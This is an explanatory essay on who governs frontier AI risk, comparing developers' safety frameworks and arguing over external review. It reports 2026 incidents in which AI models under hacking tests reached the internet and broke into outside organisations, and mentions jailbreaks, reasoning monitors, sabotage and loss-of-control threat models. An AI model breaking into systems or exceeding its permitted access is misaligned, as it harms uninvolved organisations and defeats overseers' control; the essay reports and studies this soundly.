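# Stakeholder input and external review in AI risk governance: can developers alone decide what oversight is sufficient?

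## Who decides how AI risks are managed today

AI risk governance consists of the rules, institutions and decisions that determine which dangers from artificial intelligence to guard against, how strictly, and on what evidence. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, make most of these decisions about their own models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Others can take part mainly through stakeholder input, which gives a say to people who are affected by a decision or have a role in it, and external review, in which people outside the company examine its models, claims or practices.

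Frontier AI developers usually publish a safety framework, a policy on how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks from their models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this risk management is still voluntary, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks.

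Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer is supposed to apply stronger mitigations (measures that make a harm less likely or less severe). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to "do not release" or "stop development", and those of Anthropic and OpenAI as ladders, with more demanding safeguards at each rung.

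### One model from testing to release

Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 shows how the parts work together. The company wanted to know, among other things, whether its new model crossed a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with catastrophic effect.

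Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports tests that staff ran, many of them on a version without the usual safety training so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring a virus, and the company treats scores above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Biologists who probed the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold and treated it as though it had. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached a higher threshold, for replacing the rare specialists whom a team would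 need to invent a new weapon.

In response to that finding, Anthropic adopted mitigations including classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations in real time and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. It then released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with the full safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went to vetted people and organisations. With these measures in place, Anthropic rated the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low, "but still not negligible". It released the next pair of models the same way on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

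A system card covers one model and is published when the model is released. A risk report is a broader document in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's current safety framework, requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, and the mitigations, then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far the September model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

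### The stages, and the decision at each

Other industries have managed dangerous products for decades, and the general standard for doing so is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization. Ziosi and colleagues adapt it to frontier AI in five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A developer that finds a risk too high has to mitigate it and assess it again. Each stage involves a decision that today falls mainly to the developer.

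Planning sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging its results, most importantly how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers set their own criteria, mostly as capability thresholds. These are a proxy for risk, because they describe what a model can do but not how likely or severe the harm would be. Developers can also change them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023. According to its public version history, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons in May (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the framework, propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the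 company's structure.

At the identification stage, the developer chooses which classes of risk to single out. Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for four: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research. The *International AI Safety Report* covers a wider range of risks, including fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, job losses and the erosion of human autonomy. Anthropic works on several of these outside the framework. For instance, it tests its models' hacking ability at length and reports the results in system cards. But a harm outside the four classes has no threshold in the framework, and a risk report may not cover it.

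Analysis means estimating how likely and how severe each harm is, and the developer decides what evidence is sufficient. This has become harder as models' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research as very low, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. By August, Anthropic said it had less confidence than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

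In evaluation, the developer compares the risk estimate with its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, and need explicit approval from both only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Developers sometimes delay or withhold a release. Axios reported in August (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that Anthropic had no plans to offer Model 2 to outsiders, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Neither decision in itself took a model out of use, because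 a company can run an unreleased system internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that far less is public about how companies decide whether to do so.

Mitigating a risk requires deciding how strict to be, and strict safeguards can block harmless work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards diverted requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that two months later the company cut the blocks in biology by about 85% because too many were stopping harmless work. It kept the restrictions on subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge is useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic chose both settings, although the stricter one hindered biologists and the looser one may expose the public to more risk.

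Under ISO 31000, reporting runs alongside the five stages. AI developers decide what to report to everyone else. Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, and keep dangerous information from the public. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to trying to give a brief reason for it.

Governments can override all of this, as the US did in June 2026, when its export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after someone discovered a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

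### Three questions an outsider could answer

An outside reviewer of these decisions might ask whether the developer did what it said, whether its measures work, or whether it has chosen the right standard. People often group these questions together as "oversight", although answering them requires different skills and, in part, different people.

A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and published the lapses it found. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain did not establish the safety buffer that the policy then required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and the next version of its policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. An outside reviewer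 with the policy and access to the company's records could have found the same lapses without judging how dangerous AI is. Anthropic now commissions a third party to review its compliance about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A company can pass that kind of check while its safeguards fail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had failed to notice a gap in a classifier for eleven months, and it revised an earlier rating of weapons risk for the worse. Finding such a gap takes people who know how to attack a classifier and have enough access to try, and judging a model's advice on pathogens takes biologists. Access matters more as models improve because they have become better at telling tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn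 that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Studies cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that testers find fewer of the risks when they see only a model's outputs.

These are largely questions of fact. Two competent reviewers with the same records and access should reach similar conclusions, and where they differ, more testing can help. An adequacy review also assesses whether the measures are good enough to meet a standard of acceptable risk, so it requires someone to set that standard as well as the same expertise.

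Choosing that standard involves values as well as facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every expert agreed that releasing a certain model would speed up research on several diseases but add one chance in a million per year of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected loss is ten lives a year. People who accepted all of this could still disagree about whether to release the model. Some would accept the risk for the sake of the cures. Others would object that no company may impose even a small chance of mass death on people who never agreed to it, or would want to know whether the people exposed to the risk will also get the medicine.

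A compliance reviewer still has to interpret vague wording, and a tester still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Anthropic's framework calls for developers to make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but doesn't specify how strong, and the company concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. This leaves open who would set the limit on acceptable risk for those third parties.

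### Who has a stake

Standards for AI risk management define stakeholders broadly. For example, the list in ISO/IEC 23894, which Ziosi and colleagues draw on, includes customers, suppliers, regulators, affected communities and society at large. For frontier AI, the main groups differ in what they know and in what they would lose from a bad decision.

| Stakeholder | What they know | What they stand to lose |
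|---|---|---|
| Developers and their staff | Test results, unreleased models, how the safeguards work | Revenue, trade secrets, a lead over rivals; for employees who object, perhaps a job |
| Rival developers | Their own models, and what the same safeguards cost to build | Market share, if a rule binds some firms and not others |
| Customers and users | How a model behaves in daily work, and which harmless requests it blocks | A service they depend on, privacy, money or health when a model errs |
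| Biologists and security researchers | How hard a weapon or an attack is in practice | A research tool, when safeguards are too broad |
| Outside evaluators | Testing methods, and how different companies' models compare | Access, income, reputation |
| Governments | Intelligence about attackers, the state of public defences | National security, public trust |
| Workers and communities that live with AI systems | Effects that do not show up in a laboratory test | Jobs, fair treatment, legal rights |
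| The general public, including people who never use AI | Which risks they would accept, and in return for what | Their lives in a catastrophe; the benefits, if caution goes too far |

The developer's staff hold most of the technical knowledge, and at Anthropic at least 200 of them see each risk report unredacted. Most people who would be harmed by a pandemic or an infrastructure collapse have no contract with the company and cannot avoid the risk by not buying the product. Many risk management frameworks already recommend that organisations consult affected people when scoping an assessment, but Ziosi and colleagues find that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or underused.

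## Why a developer's own judgment may not be enough

Frontier developers know their own models better than anyone else, and a catastrophe would hurt them too. Anyone arguing for outside involvement must therefore explain why a developer would still choose badly, or why choosing well would not be enough. The main arguments concern the company's incentives, the information it withholds, the mistakes its staff fail to notice, and the fact that the people who bear the risk have no part in the decision. These arguments do not all support the same remedy, and some give little support to external review.

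### Harm that falls on other people

A company that cares only about profit pays for a safety measure when the measure saves the company more than it costs. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on people outside the company. Such a company will therefore spend less on mitigation than it would if it counted everyone's losses.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that releasing a certain model with no mitigation would cause $10 billion of expected harm, meaning the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Spending m million dollars on mitigation reduces the expected harm to

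H0·exp(−km)

where H0 is $10 billion and k is 0.01 per $1 million. Each further $69 million halves the harm that is left. The developer bears a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. It chooses m to make its own total cost as small as possible:

m + s·H0·exp(−km)

The developer's total cost is lowest when the last $1 million of mitigation saves it exactly $1 million, so s·k·H0·exp(−km) = 1 and m = ln(s·k·H0)/k. If the developer counts only a tenth of the harm as its own (s = 0.1), then s·k·H0 is 10, with H0 = 10,000 in millions of dollars. It spends about $230 million and leaves $1 billion of expected harm. If it counted all the harm as its own (s = 1), it would spend about $461 million and leave $100 million.

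| Share of harm the developer bears (s) | Spending on mitigation | Expected harm left | Cost to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1 | $230 million | $1 billion | $1.23 billion |
| 0.5 | $391 million | $200 million | $591 million |
| 1 | $461 million | $100 million | $561 million |

Raising mitigation spending from $230 million to $461 million would prevent $900 million of expected harm. The developer would pay the whole extra cost but save only $90 million, so it stops at $230 million even if it has measured everything correctly. No one knows the real values of H0 and k for any frontier AI model, but the developer in this economic model spends too little whenever s is below 1 and some mitigation is worth its cost.

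Anything that raises s narrows the gap. Liability raises it by making the developer pay for other people's losses, and reputation raises it if customers or investors would abandon a company that caused harm. Altruism has the same effect. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm itself, and gives other people's losses half the weight of its own, acts as though s were 0.55. It spends about $401 million and leaves about $182 million of expected harm. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because courts cannot collect more than a company owns, and victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker.

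External review alone does not change s. A reviewer who confirms that $1 billion of expected harm remains tells the developer what it already knew, and spending more would still cost the company more than it saved. Review does help a developer that has its facts wrong. Suppose the developer believed H0 was $2 billion. It would spend about $69 million and think it had left $1 billion of expected harm, when it had left $5 billion. A reviewer who corrected the mistake could bring its spending up to $230 million, but no further unless the finding also had consequences for the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) hope that audits would have such consequences, because customers, governments and insurers could then favour developers with higher standards.

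Developers can reply that their share of the harm is already large, since a disaster could destroy the company and its staff live in the same world as everyone else. They can also say that outsiders receive benefits from AI that the company cannot charge for, such as a cure that a biologist finds with the help of AI. A company that ignored those benefits might make its safeguards too strict. Whether its safeguards are too strict or too lax therefore depends on both the harms and the benefits it leaves out. For catastrophic risks, the omitted harms are likely to be larger than the omitted benefits, although that is a judgment and not a result of the model.

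### Competition

Careful testing and strong safeguards cost money and delay releases. A rival that skips them can sell sooner or more cheaply, and customers cannot easily tell which company has done the work. A developer that wants to be careful therefore has a reason to do less than it thinks right. In the invented example, suppose every $1 million of mitigation also cost the developer $1 million in sales to a less careful rival. With s at 0.1, the developer would cut its mitigation spending from $230 million to about $161 million, and expected harm would double to $2 billion.

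Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressure can reach the people doing the assessment, as when managers push safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. Across the market, careful companies spend more on safety than less cautious ones that make similar claims.

But competition can also favour caution, since many business customers want a supplier whose models won't embarrass or endanger them. Companies also sometimes accept delays for safety. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes OpenAI's decision to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. In any case, voluntary review would do little to reduce competitive pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones bear the expense and the public remains exposed to the others. Competitive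 pressure is therefore mainly a reason for rules that bind all developers, and such rules are hard to extend to rivals in other countries.

### Information that only the company holds

Judging whether a model is safe enough requires knowing how the developer tested it, what the tests found and how the safeguards work. The developer holds most of this information and benefits if people believe its models are safe. According to Brundage and colleagues, published material rarely describes the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders who rely on this material therefore cannot tell a well-founded claim from a weak one, so someone independent should see the evidence.

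Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A full description of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it, and details of how a model might assist with a weapon are dangerous in themselves. Brundage and colleagues accept this, which is why they favour auditors who see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. That arrangement still gives more people access to secrets. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it. But if developers decide what that minimum is, they also decide how much an assessor can find out.

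### Shared blind spots

People who build a system together tend to share assumptions about how it could fail. If an assumption is wrong, all their internal checks may miss the same problem. Outsiders with different training and no stake in the project are less likely to share it, so a developer that brings them in should catch more of its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. They also report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them.

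Developers do not dispute that their own judgment may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessors can challenge assumptions that internal teams overlook. But it adds that these assessors' methods vary in quality, and that a developer can get some of the same benefit from its own staff if they are independent enough of the team that built and tested the model. Such an internal group would have full access and could start at once, but it would still report to the same executives and would probably share some beliefs with the rest of the company.

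### A say for the people exposed

One argument against letting a developer decide alone applies even if the developer makes no mistakes and cares about everyone equally. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious risk, as decisions about frontier AI do, and they have no say when a company decides internally. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside the companies bear risks they can do little to examine or contest, and propose audits as part of the answer. An auditor could help the public understand a risk, but the public does not choose the auditor either.

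If the principle required everyone's consent, it would forbid driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Most people accept that risk, partly because elected governments set the speed limits and decide who may drive. A defender of developers can argue that the same is true of AI, because legislatures are free to regulate it, and when they leave a decision to companies, voters have had their say through their representatives. This argument is weaker if few voters or legislators know about the risk. It also doesn't apply to people in other countries, who could die in a pandemic but have no vote where the developer is based. Giving everyone affected a say would not always lead to more caution, though, because patients waiting for a treatment also have a stake in a model's release.

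### The break-ins of 2026

In July and August 2026, three developers disclosed failures in their own safety work. In each case, AI models were being tested for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they reached the internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

In the first case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It did not yet know who was responsible, and Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that it went to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models had done it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the models first broke in. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company notified Hugging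 Face and told the public on 21 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two security teams got in touch. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on other services during the incident.

OpenAI could have recognized the danger before its models broke into Hugging Face during testing, but much of the relevant knowledge inside the company did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what those signs meant. The company also had software that monitors what models write as they reason, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring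 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI took longer to release a fuller account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not set a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) found that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed.

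A disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. All three happened in or around test environments run by Irregular, an outside security company. A misconfiguration had left these environments open to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

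In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found a set that their earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. In its later assessment, Anthropic reported that a wider search of about 481 million records had found no other case as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' own conduct, but it now judged that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic made both corrections itself, but it found the fourth incident only because it was preparing for an outside review.

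Meta's case became public on 5 August. The company blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CBS News (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, 2026). Irregular said the cause was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). It is less clear whether Meta chose to come forward. A news story quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) says a spokesperson "confirmed" the breach, which could mean that a reporter asked first. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask when the company had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim, and whether it had notified any federal agency.

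In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) treated the incidents as evidence against self-assessment. Freedman heads the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argued that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They pointed out that aircraft makers and drug companies do not make the final decision on whether their products pass, and that public companies do not audit their own accounts (though outside auditors have failed in other industries). They supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license private organisations to assess developers.

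Their claim fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI chose to reveal its role, but Hugging Face was already investigating and the police had a report, so that role might have come out anyway. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer, since the victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest one it then knew of was about three months old.

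Outsiders have since found some cases without being told. The evaluator Transluce reported attempts on 28 May and 9 June to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, according to the ABC News timeline. It informed the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt, and could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. A developer that chose to search its own records could have settled the matter much faster.

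The incidents also suggest that outside involvement is not safe in itself. An outside company ran the misconfigured environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that they were open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, disclosed that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It says that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

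### The case for developers' discretion

Developers have the staff, the models and the records, and outsiders would need a lot of help to replace them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people combine skill at drawing out a model's full abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. To repeat a developer's test, outsiders may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and substantial time and computing power. Even then the results can differ, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Such tests also lack settled technical standards, so two competent assessors may produce results that are hard to compare.

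Developers can also act without waiting for outside approval. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its search, and OpenAI started shutting down the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in on the day of its alert. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it says delayed its research at significant cost. If these steps had needed an outside body's approval, the delay could have allowed more harm. An outside audit may also become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, as Brundage and colleagues accept.

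Letting a developer decide what to publish and when protects other people as well as the company. Anthropic released only one of its transcripts at first, because the others could have exposed the organisations its models had broken into. A rule requiring immediate publication could have harmed those organisations again.

The strongest recent evidence for developer discretion is that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious failures when they could have hidden or played down their part in them. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. A defender of discretion could add that companies will search less thoroughly if they expect punishment for what they find. Strict enforcement does have this drawback, but a rule could reduce it by treating concealment more harshly than a reported incident.

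These disclosures cannot show how reliable voluntary disclosure is, because outsiders cannot count any similar break-ins that developers found but did not report. OpenAI and Anthropic also made their disclosures within two weeks of a highly public attack, when silence was unusually risky. Their conduct is good evidence that some companies will report embarrassing failures under those conditions, but weaker evidence that a company close to an important release would report a failure no victim had noticed.

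The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessment complements a developer's internal work and does not replace it, and Brundage and colleagues say the same of auditing. They disagree about who should control the outside work. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own criteria and widen their inquiries when they find a problem. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the Forum represents developers and several of the Brundage paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits.

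Developers' advantages are greatest in technical or urgent work, such as running a test, stopping a dangerous experiment or repairing a safeguard. Those advantages do not qualify a company to decide how much risk other people should accept, and its staff have more to gain from a release than most of the people who would bear that risk.

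## Choosing which risks are mitigated

A developer has to decide which risks to assess before it can decide how much risk to accept. If it leaves a harm out of its framework's list of risk classes, the framework does not commit the developer to test for that harm before a release or to delay a release because of it. Ziosi and colleagues note that this choice of scope also affects whom a developer consults and how it measures success.

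### How a class enters a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for choosing which risks the company fully tracks. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

Developers start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could contribute to a harm. A harm counts as plausible if someone can describe such a chain of causes. For biological weapons, OpenAI distinguishes five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each. Developers also write threat models for harm that no human intends. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report examines eight ways an AI system might commit sabotage, including poisoning the training data of later models and interfering with decisions in major governments.

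OpenAI also judges whether the harm is large and new enough. It defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A harm is net new if the same people could not have caused it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available around 2021. It is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel it at once or no feasible measure could repair it.

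OpenAI takes feedback on these judgments "where appropriate" from academics, specialists in the relevant field, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, then reviews and approves the threat models, and the outsiders have no vote under the framework.

The company then needs a test. OpenAI runs automated tests whose warning levels it sets in advance, and it can follow them with slower work, such as laboratory studies or having specialists try to draw out dangerous help. It also sets the thresholds that trigger mitigations. A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI will not release a model at High without adequate safeguards,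 and it has committed to halt development of a model at Critical until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

Listing a risk can therefore be expensive for the company. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of a class of risk it had tracked for more than a year. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded only the night before that the model might have reached the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results.

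Developers can also demote a class of risk without dropping it. OpenAI has five "Research Categories", for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI moved it there in 2025 because it considered the threat models too immature. Anthropic had already demoted the same class in October 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more evaluation but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require them.

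### What five developers track

The table below compares five of the twelve developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued the versions shown in 2025 and may have revised their lists since.

| Developer and framework | Main classes | Handled separately, or still exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons (in a separate framework for legal compliance) |
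| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; autonomous replication; deliberate underperformance in tests; undermining of safeguards. Manipulation is in a separate framework for legal compliance |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research | Misalignment |
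| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | – |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | – |

All five frameworks track biological and chemical weapons, and none has a main category for fraud, job losses or harm to users' mental health. Developers read one another's frameworks, so this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent choices would be. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria.

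The largest disagreement is over cyberattacks, which four of the five track and Anthropic's main policy leaves out. Before February 2026, that policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment". GovAI found that version 3.0 removed all of these without explanation, and suggested that Anthropic might now consider them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By the summer, Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, the blogger Zvi (2026) called it "odd, even now" to exclude cyber risks from the core threat models. Zvi understood the argument that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough, but thought a developer has to deal with the risk in practice.

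Anthropic does cover cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian law. The framework also covers nuclear and radiological threats, and rates models in tiers for each threat. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that the law should require frontier developers to test for offensive cyber operations, one of four classes on its proposed list. The company says it wants its main policy to stay focused on the most severe harms, with separate documents for legal duties that go further. Even so, someone who read only the main policy would get a poor idea of what Anthropic tests for, and the regular risk reports under that policy need not treat cyber offence as a separate threat.

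### The removal of persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. It dropped this category in the version of its framework that introduced the five criteria. OpenAI wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and support laws and technical standards for showing where AI-generated content comes from.

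These measures can reduce harm. But once persuasion was no longer a tracked class, OpenAI could choose whether to test a new model's persuasive ability against a threshold, report the result to the Safety Advisory Group or hold back a model that was too persuasive.

OpenAI has a good argument for treating influence operations this way. An operation may use hundreds of accounts to produce posts that are individually harmless, so the company is more likely to catch it by monitoring patterns of use than by testing the model before release. The argument is weaker for a model that manipulates the person talking to it. That influence happens within the conversation, so a developer can at least partly test for it in advance.

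The severity criterion could also exclude election interference, because it measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. A campaign that swung a national election might kill no one and destroy nothing, and would then not count as severe, however much it mattered to voters. OpenAI did not discuss this or explain why such harms should fall below the threshold.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 rewrite, also objected to the thresholds for the classes that remained, "especially for cyber". It pointed out that cyber was the only class in which a high score triggered safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. Setting the cyber threshold badly, or removing the class, could therefore also weaken protection against loss of control.

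Other institutions took a different view of persuasion. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI names it as one of four risks that developers must address. In May 2026 the law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, though not into the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none yet for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it.

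### How laws define the class

A company can rewrite its own list at any time, while a legal definition binds it until lawmakers or regulators change it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, applies to "catastrophic risk". A risk has to pass three tests to qualify:

- The developer's work on a frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
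- The harm must arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must do one of a few listed things. It may give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available. It may carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

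The bill excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. Losses in share value do not count as property damage.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) came first and uses nearly the same definition, with the same figures and single-incident requirement and a similar list of conduct. A company that meets one definition will therefore have little new to assess under the other.

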